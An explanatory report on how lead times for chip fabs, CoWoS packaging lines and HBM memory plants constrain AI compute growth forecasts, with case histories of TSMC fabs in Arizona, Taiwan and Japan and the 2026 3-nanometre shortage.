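# Lead times for chip fabs, packaging lines and memory plants, and the AI growth scenarios they allow

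## How the time needed to build a plant limits a growth forecast

AI accelerators, most commonly Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs, are the processors that train and run large AI models. Nearly every forecast of AI progress assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the supply of these chips grows at some yearly rate. The chips come from a small number of very expensive plants, and it can take years to get from the decision to build a plant to volume production. The number of accelerators the world can make in 2028 therefore depends largely on what a handful of companies decided in 2025 and 2026. A reader can check a growth forecast without any view about AI itself by working out how much plant capacity it requires and whether anyone ordered that capacity in time.

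### One chip, three plants

Nvidia's main accelerator at the end of 2025 was the B300. Its processor starts on a silicon wafer in a fab, or chip factory, owned by the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC, which has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for chips this advanced. TSMC makes the B300 processor with its 5-nanometre family of processes, N5, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses the 3-nanometre family, N3. Each wafer holds dozens of dies, the separate pieces of silicon that become processors, and some fail testing.

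While a fab makes an accelerator's logic dies, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of it. On a packaging line, TSMC joins the dies and memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a technology it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The research group Epoch AI estimates that a typical accelerator's logic dies go through the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before it ships.

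Epoch AI's *Methodology* has formulas for converting a number of finished chips into the wafers and memory they used up. Turned round, they give a ceiling on output. The number of accelerators per month cannot exceed any of these quantities:

- logic wafers per month × accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work
- CoWoS wafers per month × packages per wafer × share of packages that work
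- gigabytes of HBM per month ÷ gigabytes per accelerator × share of packages that work

The share of working packages appears in every line because a failed package also wastes its die and memory. Actual output is the smallest of the three numbers. If the fabs make dies for 100,000 accelerators, the packaging lines can handle 80,000 and the memory plants can supply 60,000, output is 60,000 accelerators. Building another fab would not increase it.

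The scarcest input has changed several times in two years. Epoch AI estimates that four US chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took 98% to 99% of all CoWoS packaging capacity around the turn of 2025. That share fell to about 85% after TSMC added packaging lines, while memory became scarcer. The same four companies used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, up from 66% the year before. They took only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that they could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new fabs.

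The supply of logic chips then tightened too. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, reported in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that cloud companies now named TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck. Six months later, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he described packaging as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Wafers and packaging can both be bottlenecks because TSMC sizes its packaging lines to its wafer supply. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, the analysts Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) write that there is no point in over-investing in CoWoS packaging if no wafers arrive to fill it. A growth forecast has to fit within the limits on logic, packaging and memory in the same year.

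### From decision to finished chip

Any large expansion passes through roughly the same stages, whichever of the three plants it concerns. The details below are those of a fab.

1. The company decides and commits the money. It works from customers' forecasts, which it marks down, since every customer expects to win. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," was how Wei described adding them up on TSMC's July call.
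2. It secures land and permits. Permits take longer in Europe and North America than in Asia, according to the industry supplier Entegris.
3. Builders put up the shell and the cleanroom, the dust-controlled floor that must exist before any chipmaking tool can go in. An executive of the fab builder Exyte, whose figures Semiconductor Digest reported, gave 40,000 square metres as a possible cleanroom size and 30 to 40 million hours of work for the construction.
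4. Tools arrive and crews install them. Exyte's example has 2,000 tools with some 50 connections each. Some owners reserve the scarcest machines 18 to 24 months ahead.
5. Engineers qualify the line. They run test wafers until the process is stable and customers accept the chips.
6. Output climbs from the first wafers to the full rate. This is the ramp.
7. Each wafer then needs its own time in production. The electronics trade association ECIA puts manufacturing at anything from 12 weeks to more than six months, including assembly and test.

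In January 2026, TSMC's Arizona site had plants at almost every one of these stages. The first fab was in volume production. The second had a finished building but did not yet have its tools, the third was under construction, and TSMC was applying for permits for a fourth and for a packaging plant. TSMC had also just bought a second piece of land for later expansion.

The stages overlap, because a company can order tools while the building is still under construction. They also differ a lot in cost. Exyte's executive put the whole investment above $20 billion and the building alone at $4 to 6 billion. A chipmaker that expects growth can therefore build cleanrooms early and put off most of the spending, and its wait will then be much shorter than if it still had to construct the building.

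The lead time is the time from a firm decision to add capacity until that capacity delivers at volume. Published figures differ because they cover different stages. The US trade association SIA (2022) gave an average of 18 to 24 months for building a fab. LaPedus's *Which Chipmakers Are Building New Fabs in '25?* quotes Christian Dieseldorff, an analyst at the equipment makers' association SEMI, as giving one and a half to two years from the start of construction to the start of volume production. That excludes the decision and permits before construction and the ramp afterwards. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp. The figure given in July was five to seven years, but it includes developing a new process, which isn't necessary for making more 3-nanometre wafers.

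The arithmetic below uses a lead time of 2.5 years for a new leading-edge fab and one year for a quick addition, such as new machines in an existing building. Actual lead times vary around both values.

The lead time determines the order cutoff, which is the last date a company can order capacity and still add to output by a target date. Dieseldorff says that production in 2027 requires construction to start in 2025. With a lead time of 2.5 years, the cutoff for adding output by the end of 2028 was in the middle of 2026. With a lead time of one year, the cutoff is the end of 2027, so companies have another year to order a packaging line or a memory line conversion. Chips that ship by the target date also need their wafers some weeks or months earlier, so the true cutoff is a little sooner.

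Capacity on order is capacity that a company has committed to and is building or equipping but that is not yet producing. Announcements do not reliably indicate it. When TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July 2026, analysts asked twice for a schedule, and Wei replied that there was a plan but no firm dates, so the addition was still an intention. The Chinese-language transcript of TSMC's October call in 张's *台积电法说会* lists nearly 20 plants under construction. It also projects that yearly capacity in the 2-nanometre family will more than double in 2027 and that an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan will reach volume production in the first half of 2028. The Tainan fab would go from announcement to volume production in less than two years, at a site where TSMC already runs a cluster of fabs.

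### The lead-time test

Call present capacity C. A forecast wants capacity to grow by a factor g every year, and new capacity takes L years to arrive. L years from now, capacity must stand at C × g^L. An order that a company places today arrives only at the end of that stretch, so everything that starts up before then must be on order already. Hence:

capacity on order today = (g^L − 1) × present capacity

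| Growth per year | On order if L = 1 year | On order if L = 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| ×1.15 | 0.15 × present capacity | 0.4 × present capacity |
| ×1.65 | 0.65 × present capacity | 2.5 × present capacity |
| ×2 | 1 × present capacity | 4.7 × present capacity |

Suppose a company runs ten fabs and is forecast to double its output every year. With a lead time of 2.5 years, it needs the equivalent of about 47 more fabs on order. Ten of these must open in the first year, 20 in the second, and nearly 17 in the six months after that. If the lead time were one year, the company would need only ten fabs on order, and if it were 3.5 years, it would need more than 100.

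This is why the same growth rate can be routine for one kind of plant and out of reach for another, and why a well-run industry can end up badly short of capacity. TSMC said on its October call that its capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year (reported for a Korean news site by 박, 2026, in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). At 7% a year and a lead time of 2.5 years, a company needs about 0.18 times its present capacity on order. If customers suddenly want 65% a year, it needs about 14 times that amount on order, and any capacity it orders now will take 2.5 years to arrive.

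The formula can also be solved for growth. If capacity on order equals a fraction r of present capacity, capacity can grow steadily by a factor of at most (1 + r)^(1/L) a year, where L is the lead time in years. A company with as much capacity on order as it has running can double in a year if L is 1, but can grow by only about 32% a year if L is 2.5.

The test has several weaknesses. It assumes steady growth, but a scenario that starts slowly and speeds up later can require fewer orders today. For such a scenario, it is better to compare capacity directly at the target date. The test also counts only net additions, so it understates how much a company must order if it is retiring old lines. It treats the lead time L as fixed, although companies under pressure do shorten it, as TSMC did when it brought its second Arizona fab forward. The weakest assumption is that more output requires more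 plant, which is often false over a year or two.

### More chips from the same plants

Manufacturers can convert existing lines much faster than they can build new plants, but conversion takes capacity away from other products. TSMC is moving 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production, and on its April call it described plans to close two old fabs that process smaller wafers and to use the space for leading-edge chips. Moving the tools may reduce the output of some AI chips, since the B300 is made on the 5-nanometre lines.

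Chipmakers can also make more AI chips by making fewer chips for other customers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that smartphone chips would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If TSMC moved 5% of those wafers to accelerators, it could make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7 chips. Moving 25% would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7 chips, provided there was enough memory and packaging for them.

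If AI already uses a share s of some input, reallocating the rest can multiply AI's supply by at most 1/s. In 2025, AI used about a tenth of advanced logic capacity, so reallocation could in principle have raised its supply up to tenfold, and a lead-time test on AI's own wafers would have been far too strict. AI already used about 90% of HBM, so reallocation could have raised that supply by a factor of only 1.1. The test should therefore cover the total capacity that could serve AI, counting the share AI doesn't yet use as a reserve that it can draw down once.

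The remaining source of extra chips is better yield and throughput. Epoch AI puts the share of working dies at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, so a fab that improves from 70% to 85% gets 21% more chips from the same wafers. Running the tools harder also helps, but the possible gain is limited. According to SIA, plants were already at more than 95% utilisation during the 2021 chip shortage. Reaching that level took time, and Yinug warned in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* that it was nothing like "flipping a switch". Chiam and colleagues expect N3 lines to run above 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, which suggests those lines have little slack left.

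SEMI calculates that the time a wafer spends in the fab has grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, a rate that doubles it in five years, and argues that the same tools therefore process fewer wafers. This follows only if the number of wafers in process stays the same, because a fab's output equals the number of wafers in process divided by the time each one takes. A fab that can keep more wafers in process may not lose any output.

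All three sources help in a shortage, but they run out. If capacity must grow 65% a year to meet a forecast, a yield gain of 21% covers less than five months of that growth.

### What is supposed to grow

Forecasters usually count computing power rather than wafers, often in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 processor. Computing power can grow faster than plant capacity because each generation of chips is more powerful. Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of those shipments doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful.

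Only the part of growth in computing power that comes from chip production therefore belongs in the lead-time test. *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, splits annual growth into a factor of 1.35 for chip efficiency and 1.65 for chip production. With a lead time L of 2.5 years, a growth factor of 1.65 means that 2.5 times present capacity has to be on order. Using the combined factor of about 2.25 would wrongly put that figure at 6.6 times.

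This correction is easy to overdo, because a more powerful chip often contains more silicon and more memory. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM and the B300 carries 288, so if Nvidia sold as many B300s as it once sold H200s, the demand on memory plants would double. Each type of plant therefore needs its own divisor: computing power per logic wafer for the fab, per gigabyte for the memory plant, and per unit of packaging area for the CoWoS line. Using a single figure for performance per chip makes the forecast look more achievable than it is, especially where memory is the scarce input.

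Forecasters also switch between the chips made in a year and the stock of chips in use, which respond very differently to a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed AI computing power in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, and that the world's total stock tripled during the year. Ignoring chips that wear out, a tripled stock means that the 2025 installations made up two thirds of it at the end of the year. If no plant capacity had then been added and installations had stayed flat through 2026, the stock would still have grown by two thirds. A scenario for total computing power can therefore look healthy for a year or so after plant capacity stops growing. But when shipments grow quickly, the last two years of them make up most of the stock, as Epoch AI notes, so yearly output must soon triple as well for the stock to keep tripling.

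### Three verdicts

After these adjustments, a scenario gives the capacity required from each of the three types of plant by a certain date. The comparison has three possible outcomes.

A growth scenario is feasible if the capacity already running, the capacity on order that will reach volume production in time, and reasonable gains from conversion, reallocation and better yields together meet its requirement. Delays could still prevent it, but it doesn't depend on any new decision to build capacity.

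If existing plants and those on order cannot meet a growth forecast, the missing capacity can still be ordered as long as the order cutoff has not passed. Whether it gets built then depends less on engineering than on whether TSMC or a memory maker will commit tens of billions of dollars based on customers' demand forecasts that it does not fully believe.

If a growth scenario requires more chips, packaging or memory than existing and ordered plants can supply, and it is too late to order new plants that would be ready in time, the scenario depends on capacity that nobody ordered. More money can close the gap only by shortening the lead time or getting more output from existing lines, and a defender of the scenario has to say which of the two will happen and by how much.

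A growth scenario needs enough capacity from all three kinds of plant, so it fails if any one falls short. Consider a scenario that in December 2026 calls for three times today's logic and packaging capacity by the end of 2028, with none of the extra capacity on order. The packaging lines could still be ready, since their lead time is one year and they can be ordered as late as the end of 2027. Fabs have a lead time of 2.5 years and had to be ordered by the middle of 2026, so the scenario fails unless wafers can be diverted from other customers. A scenario that is feasible now can also become infeasible later. For example, a forecast that depends on a new fab by the end of 2030 fails if nobody has ordered the fab by the middle of 2028.

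## How long a leading-edge fab takes: TSMC in Taiwan and Arizona

The mid-2028 cutoff in that example is based on a lead time of 2.5 years for a leading-edge fab. Published figures range from 1.5 to 7 years. If capacity has to grow 65% a year, companies need 1.7 times present capacity on order when a fab takes 2 years, and 8.5 times when it takes 4.5. Much of the spread in published figures arises because the sources count different stages, but some fabs do take longer, and the histories of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan show where the extra time comes from.

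### What the published figures count

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives two to four years as the typical time to complete a fab in any country. It covers 635 fabs that companies built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, using dates from SEMI's World Fab Forecast database. These fabs took an average of 682 days, a little over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. Permits and site preparation bring the total to more than two years.

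Over the whole period, the regional averages are fairly close: 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 690 in Europe and the Middle East, 701 in China, 736 in the Americas and 781 in Southeast Asia. The gap between the United States and East Asia opened later. American fabs took an average of 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, a rise of 38%. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days in the 1990s to 703 in the 2000s, then fell to 642 in the 2010s. In the 2010s, an American fab took on average about nine months longer than a Taiwanese one, counting from the start of construction.

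These averages mix leading-edge fabs with plants for much simpler chips, and only 22 of the American projects date from the 2010s. They also leave out expansions at existing sites, which TSMC and Samsung often prefer. VerWey counted only fabs that had started production by December 2020, so a fab begun at the start of 2018 was included only if it took less than three years. The figures for the 2010s are therefore probably too low.

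Size seems to affect build time less than one might expect. VerWey looked separately at very large fabs, which can start at least 100,000 wafers a month. In each of the five regions that had any, their average build time was within three months of the region's overall average, sometimes longer and sometimes shorter.

LaPedus quotes a SEMI estimate of one and a half to two years, which agrees with VerWey's average. The two figures are hardly independent, though, because SEMI compiles the database that VerWey used.

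Herbert Blaschitz, the executive of the fab builder Exyte, starts counting earlier, with permits and design, and stops when the fab can start wafers. Semiconductor Digest reported the totals as about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan, 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* has the breakdown:

| Region | Months before construction starts | Months of construction | Total |
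|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |

Permits and design can take longer than the first column shows, up to 20 months in the United States and 13 in Taiwan. In Exyte's schedule, construction starts at the short end of that range, and any remaining permit or design work continues alongside it.

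Exyte's total for Taiwan is 19 months for permits, design and construction, but Taiwanese fabs of the 2010s in VerWey's data averaged 21 months from the start of construction alone. The most likely explanation is that Exyte stops counting when the plant is finished and VerWey when production starts. Exyte's construction period is shorter than VerWey's by about eight months in Taiwan and six in the United States, which is plausible for the time between finishing a plant and starting production. Exyte may also have described a well-run recent project, while VerWey's average includes many that were older or less well run.

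TSMC's figures cover the most stages. Wei's times for building a fab and ramping it to full output add up to three to five years. He gave them in April 2026 when an analyst asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-plant project. As head of the dominant manufacturer, he has some interest in making entry look slow. The longer figure from July applies to A14, the process generation after N2.

| Figure | Counting from | Counting to | Months |
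|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI, quoted by LaPedus | start of construction | volume production | 18–24 |
| VerWey, world average | start of construction | production | 22 |
| Exyte, Taiwan | permits and design | fab able to start wafers | 19–20 |
| Exyte, United States | permits and design | fab able to start wafers | 38 |
| TSMC, building only | start of building | start of ramp | 24–36 |
| TSMC, building and ramp | start of building | full output | 36–60 |
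| TSMC, new process | process development | high-volume production | 60–84 |

### Arizona's first fab

TSMC (2020) announced on 15 May 2020 that it intended to build a 5-nanometre fab in Arizona with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. It planned to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021, 11 months after the announcement. The first chipmaking tools arrived 20 months later, in December 2022, and TSMC (2022) confirmed the 2024 production date.

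Installing the tools was the hard part in Arizona. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told analysts that too few workers there had the specialised skills to do it, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. TSMC moved the start of production to 2025 and, as Fortune (2023) reported, considered flying in people from Taiwan to help.

High-volume production then began in the fourth quarter of 2024. TSMC described this in its annual report as "earlier than scheduled", which is true of the revised schedule, but under the 2020 plan the fab opened at the end of its target year. The well-known delay therefore explains little of the total time, because TSMC had allowed about four years from the beginning.

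The whole project took 53 to 55 months from announcement to volume production:

- announcement to start of construction: 11 months
- start of construction to first tools: 20 months
- first tools to volume production: 22 to 24 months

The last stage is the longest, although it overlaps with construction. The first tools can arrive before the building is ready for the rest, and moving them is a considerable operation. VerWey cites the Dutch manufacturer ASML as saying that one of its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

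The fab was also far below its present capacity when volume production started. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that the fab's capacity is growing by a factor of 1.8 during 2026. At the beginning of 2026, more than a year after the official start, it therefore had about 56% of the capacity planned for the end of the year. Part of the increase may be a later expansion beyond the original design, but the figure fits the slower end of Wei's range of one to two years for a ramp.

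### Arizona's second fab

The second fab is further behind its original schedule than the first fab ever was. By December 2022, TSMC had started building it and planned to make 3-nanometre chips there in 2026. It later moved the date to 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Wei brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for more chips. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives the target as the third quarter of that year.

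TSMC finished the structure in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). In January 2025 the company expected to move tools in by the end of that year, according to the newsletter techsoda's summary of its earnings call. By July 2026 the planned move-in was the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Tom's Hardware had listed the fab as "equipping" in June, so some tools may have arrived earlier.

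Going by Chen's date, construction to first tools took at least 46 to 48 months, more than twice as long as at the first fab. That includes at least nine months between the structure's completion and the planned move-in, so it isn't a good measure of the time needed to build a fab in Arizona. A company unsure of demand has good reason to delay buying tools. Once customers pressed for more, TSMC found it could bring production forward.

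The second fab would go from first tools in the fourth quarter of 2026 to volume production in the third quarter of 2027. That is 7 to 11 months, or 13 to 15 if tools did begin to arrive in June, which looks very fast given that the first fab took 22 to 24. If the second fab took that long, volume production would start in the second half of 2028, roughly the schedule TSMC has just abandoned.

There are decent reasons to expect it to go faster. TSMC has installed a fab on this site before, and it has made 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan since late 2022. Tom's Hardware reports that it has also cut the time it takes to validate new tools and reach high-volume manufacturing by more than 20%, partly by using AI to compare and tune machine settings. But cutting 22 to 24 months by 20% still leaves about 18 or 19, so most of the planned saving has to come from experience and from starting with a finished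 building. Any forecast that counts on wafers from this fab in 2027 depends on TSMC achieving the planned saving.

Construction in Arizona does not appear to be getting faster. TSMC broke ground on the third fab around the end of April 2025 (Evertiq, 2025), and Chen gives September 2027 as the date for its first tools. That is 29 months, compared with 20 at the first fab. TSMC's target for volume production at the third fab is the end of the decade.

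The fifth fab, where work began on 4 December 2026, has no published production date. The first fab took 42 to 44 months from the start of construction to volume production. If the fifth takes as long, it will begin volume production in mid-2030.

### Kaohsiung and Kumamoto

The third phase of TSMC's Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, appears in SEMI's list of construction starts for 2025 (TSMC calls each fab building on a larger site a phase). By June 2026 Tom's Hardware listed the building as equipped, with production due to ramp up by the end of the year. If SEMI's year is right, it was equipped within 18 months of the start of construction, and the ramp should begin within 24 months, compared with 42 to 44 for TSMC's first fab in Arizona.

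SEMI's list was a forecast and gave no month, so the Kaohsiung figures are upper limits that hold only if the year is correct. The Kaohsiung fab also had a much easier start than a fab on a new site, because TSMC was already running the first phase there on the same process. TSMC's plan for another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan has a similar advantage. A company opening a new site has to recruit staff and arrange water and electricity. VerWey notes that a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and that a leading-edge one can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

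Even in Taiwan, building a fab quickly doesn't guarantee quick output. The same SEMI list shows construction of the third phase of Fab 20 in Hsinchu starting in 2025. Tom's Hardware expects TSMC to use that building for A14, so the production date depends on when that process is ready. A14 should enter high-volume production in late 2028, around three years or more after construction began.

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, took longer than Kaohsiung but less time than Arizona. TSMC announced it in November 2021, started construction in April 2022 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, 37 months after the announcement and 32 months after construction began. The fab makes 28- and 22-nanometre chips on processes that TSMC had already run for years, but going from the start of construction to production still took about 13 months longer than VerWey's average for Japan.

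| Fab | Announcement to construction | Construction to first tools | First tools to volume production | Construction to volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 11 | 20 | 22–24 | 42–44 |
| Arizona, second | already under construction | 46–48 | 7–11 (planned) | 55–57 (planned) |
| Kumamoto, first | 5 | – | – | 32 |
| Kaohsiung, third phase | – | – | – | at most 24 (planned) |

*All figures in months. The second Arizona fab's construction figures are minimums, because work had begun before the first date given.*

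Some of Arizona's extra time seems to come from building in a new country, not from American conditions. TSMC's Kumamoto fab in Japan took at least eight months longer than Kaohsiung, and Arizona took 10 to 12 months longer than Kumamoto. This is a crude comparison of three fabs, and the Kumamoto fab didn't need the most difficult tools.

The schedule for Kumamoto's second fab also followed demand. In October 2025, according to TrendForce, Wei said construction had begun and the ramp would depend on customers and the market. Tom's Hardware described construction as stalled in June 2026. By then TSMC had changed the plan from 7-nanometre-class chips to 3-nanometre ones and set volume production for 2028.

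### Why the United States is slower

Permits get most of the blame for delays in Arizona. In Taiwan, TSMC and its suppliers build in industrial zones where one permit from a central authority is generally enough, while in Arizona they need thousands of approvals from four levels of government. This comparison comes from press coverage quoted in *It's Still Hard to Build Things in the US* (2025), a post on the political blog Hot Air, but Wei has described the same problem. Where local rules for a chip plant didn't exist, TSMC assembled experts to write them. It ended up with 18,000 rules at a cost of $35 million, according to TechSpot.

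In Exyte's breakdown, an American fab takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one, with eight of those months coming before construction starts and 11 during construction. This suggests that faster approval of the initial permits would remove well under half of the gap. European fabs start construction four months sooner than American ones, then take the same 24 months to build.

The CSET data are weak evidence for the permit reform that VerWey argues for. They count time only from the start of construction, so delays in getting permission to build cannot have caused the 38% rise in American building times. Permits needed during construction could have contributed. Wei complained that "every step requires a permit", according to the South China Morning Post, and that even after approval the work takes at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

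Work is slower in the United States and Europe partly because crews there don't build around the clock, as Taiwanese crews do. Blaschitz puts more weight on experience. Drawings for a Taiwanese fab leave out about half of what a Western drawing contains, because the builders do this work every day and don't need the detail. The skills are also specialised. Nikkei's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona* describes projects that need tens of thousands of technicians to place pipes for gas, chemicals and water, where mistakes can later reduce the production line's output. The United States started 22 new fabs in the 2010s sample, down from 55 in the 1990s sample, so its builders had much less practice.

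Size could also play a part, since TSMC's Arizona cleanrooms are about twice as large as those of a typical logic fab, but VerWey's figures for very large fabs give little support for this.

Some of these difficulties mainly affect the first project. TSMC doesn't have to write its 18,000 rules again for every building, and in April 2026 Wei expressed "much more confidence than last year" after the experience in Arizona. Congress has also exempted certain fabs from federal environmental assessments, but the exemption doesn't cover state and local permits or ease the shortage of skilled installers. The time the second fab takes to go from installing tools to starting production will be the first good test of how much TSMC has learned.

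### Which lead time to use

Location and experience have the greatest effect on permits, construction and the first installation of tools. Location affects the equipment much less, because the same few manufacturers supply fabs everywhere and, according to Exyte, charge similar prices. TSMC reports comparable yields in Arizona and Taiwan, so a finished fab in Arizona does not seem to perform worse.

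Ramping up production also takes time wherever the fab is. TSMC's 3-nanometre process entered volume production in late 2022 and reached around 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2023, according to reports that Tom's Hardware cites. That output required two or three buildings.

A forecaster has to allow for this, because a fab that has just entered volume production makes only a fraction of its eventual output. If output rises linearly from zero to full capacity over R years, the fab makes half as many wafers in that time as it would at full capacity. Its cumulative output from then on is the same as if it had opened at full capacity R/2 years later. For Wei's ramp of one to two years, that is a delay of 6 to 12 months.

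The evidence suggests that TSMC needs roughly two to two and a half years from decision to volume production for another fab at an existing site in Taiwan, using a process already in production. VerWey's average for the 2010s and the Kaohsiung fab give 21 to 24 months from the start of construction, and permits and design add as much as six months. Including half the ramp brings the total to two and a half to three and a half years. The 2.5 years used so far is reasonable for a Taiwanese fab's first volume output, but optimistic for a forecast that needs the fab's full capacity.

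For the United States, VerWey's 30 months of construction and Exyte's 14 months of preparation add up to 44 months. TSMC's first Arizona fab took 53 to 55 months. A sensible range is 44 to 55 months to volume production. Including half the ramp makes it a little over four to five and a half years.

If the company already has a finished shell, only tool installation and qualification remain. The Arizona fabs suggest this takes 7 to 24 months, although nobody has yet achieved 7 months there. If the fab depends on a process still in development, the five to seven years for A14 are a better guide, although most of that time may already have passed when the company orders the building.

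TSMC can raise output faster by building more fabs at once, but the wait for the first additional wafer stays about the same. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC built or converted nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. A Taiwanese fab ordered in December 2026 would reach volume production between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029, and an American one between August 2030 and July 2031.

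## The 3-nanometre shortage of 2026 and 2027: capacity that was not ordered in time

TSMC needs two to two and a half years to take a new Taiwanese fab from decision to volume production. To have one ready for the start of 2026, it had to commit between mid-2023 and the start of 2024. AI was then a modest part of its business, and even in 2025 AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of its revenue. By 2026 nearly every designer of AI chips wanted 3-nanometre wafers, and TSMC lacked the floor space to make enough of them. Asked on TSMC's July 2026 call how far demand exceeded supply, Wei called it "a very big gap" but gave no number.

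### What TSMC spent and when the capacity arrives

TSMC's capital spending, which covers buildings and machines, did not rise in the first two years of the AI boom. It averaged about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, compared with $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. In January 2026 TSMC reported that it had spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. Its totals of $101 billion for 2023 to 2025 and $167 billion for 2021 to 2025 imply about $30.3 billion for 2023 and $66 billion for 2021 and 2022 combined.

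The budget for 2026 is about twice as large. It began the year at $52 to 56 billion, and in July TSMC raised it to $60 to 64 billion. Wei said the main reason was customer demand, followed by higher tool prices. TSMC confirmed the budget in October. It had spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, about as much as in all of 2025, and has to spend another $19 to 23 billion in the last quarter to stay within the range.

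Very little of this spending increases chip output in the same year. When an analyst asked in January whether the larger budget would balance supply and demand in 2027, Wei replied that, because fabs take so long to build, it would contribute "almost none" in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC was spending to increase supply in 2028 and 2029, when he hoped the gap would narrow. The last row of the table gives TSMC's own account of this lag, and the other rows apply the same lag to earlier years.

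| Year of spending | Amount | Main years in which the capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $30.3 billion | 2025–2026 |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 2026–2027 |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 2027–2028 |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion (planned) | 2028–2029 |

The match is rough, because a company that puts machines into a finished building gets output sooner than the table suggests. Some of the 2026 money must be going into machines for fabs that open in 2027. Still, the table explains a good deal about 2026, when most of the new capacity came from two budgets of about $30 billion that TSMC had set before it expected anything like the present demand.

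Doubling the budget won't double the capacity it buys. TSMC says each thousand wafers per month of N2 capacity costs substantially more than the same amount of N3, and it is now paying inflated prices for tools. About 70% to 80% of the 2026 budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion, goes to advanced processes. The rest pays for older speciality processes, packaging, testing and the masks that carry chip patterns.

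### Why so many customers needed N3 at once

N3 was at first a process for phone and personal computer chips. It began shipping for revenue in 2023, but its first version had poor yields and cost too much for the extra density. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel took most of the early output, mostly on a cheaper second version. AI accelerators mostly stayed on the 5-nanometre family.

That changed within about a year. Chiam and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis describe how all the main accelerator families moved to N3 by 2026. Google's TPU v7 was already in production on N3 in 2025. Nvidia moved from its 5-nanometre-class Blackwell chips to Rubin, Amazon moved with Trainium3, and Meta followed at lower volumes with its MTIA chips. AMD had switched one generation earlier. In a Rubin system, the central processor, the switch that links the accelerators and some of the parts that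 drive the optical cables have also moved to 3-nanometre silicon.

TSMC says it now starts work with customers on a new design at least two to three years in advance, so it probably knew by 2023 or 2024 which process Rubin and its rivals would use. But it seems to have misjudged how many of these chips customers would want.

TSMC's usual way of planning made the error harder to fix. In April the company explained that it has historically stopped adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. It also reserves land in Taiwan for the newest process, because the engineers ramping it up need to work closely with research and development. Both habits make sense if customers move to a newer process after a few years. A TSMC process used to earn its highest revenue in its second or third year of mass production, as a UBS analyst pointed out on the January call, but recent ones still earn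 very high revenue in their fourth or fifth. N3 was in its fourth year in 2026. TSMC had prepared its new Taiwanese buildings for N2 just as demand for N3 was climbing again.

Spending more could not quickly end the shortage, because TSMC had no spare cleanroom space for more N3 machines. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that TSMC would not be able to fully meet demand for the next two years. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, a summary of the April call, forecasts tight supply for three years.

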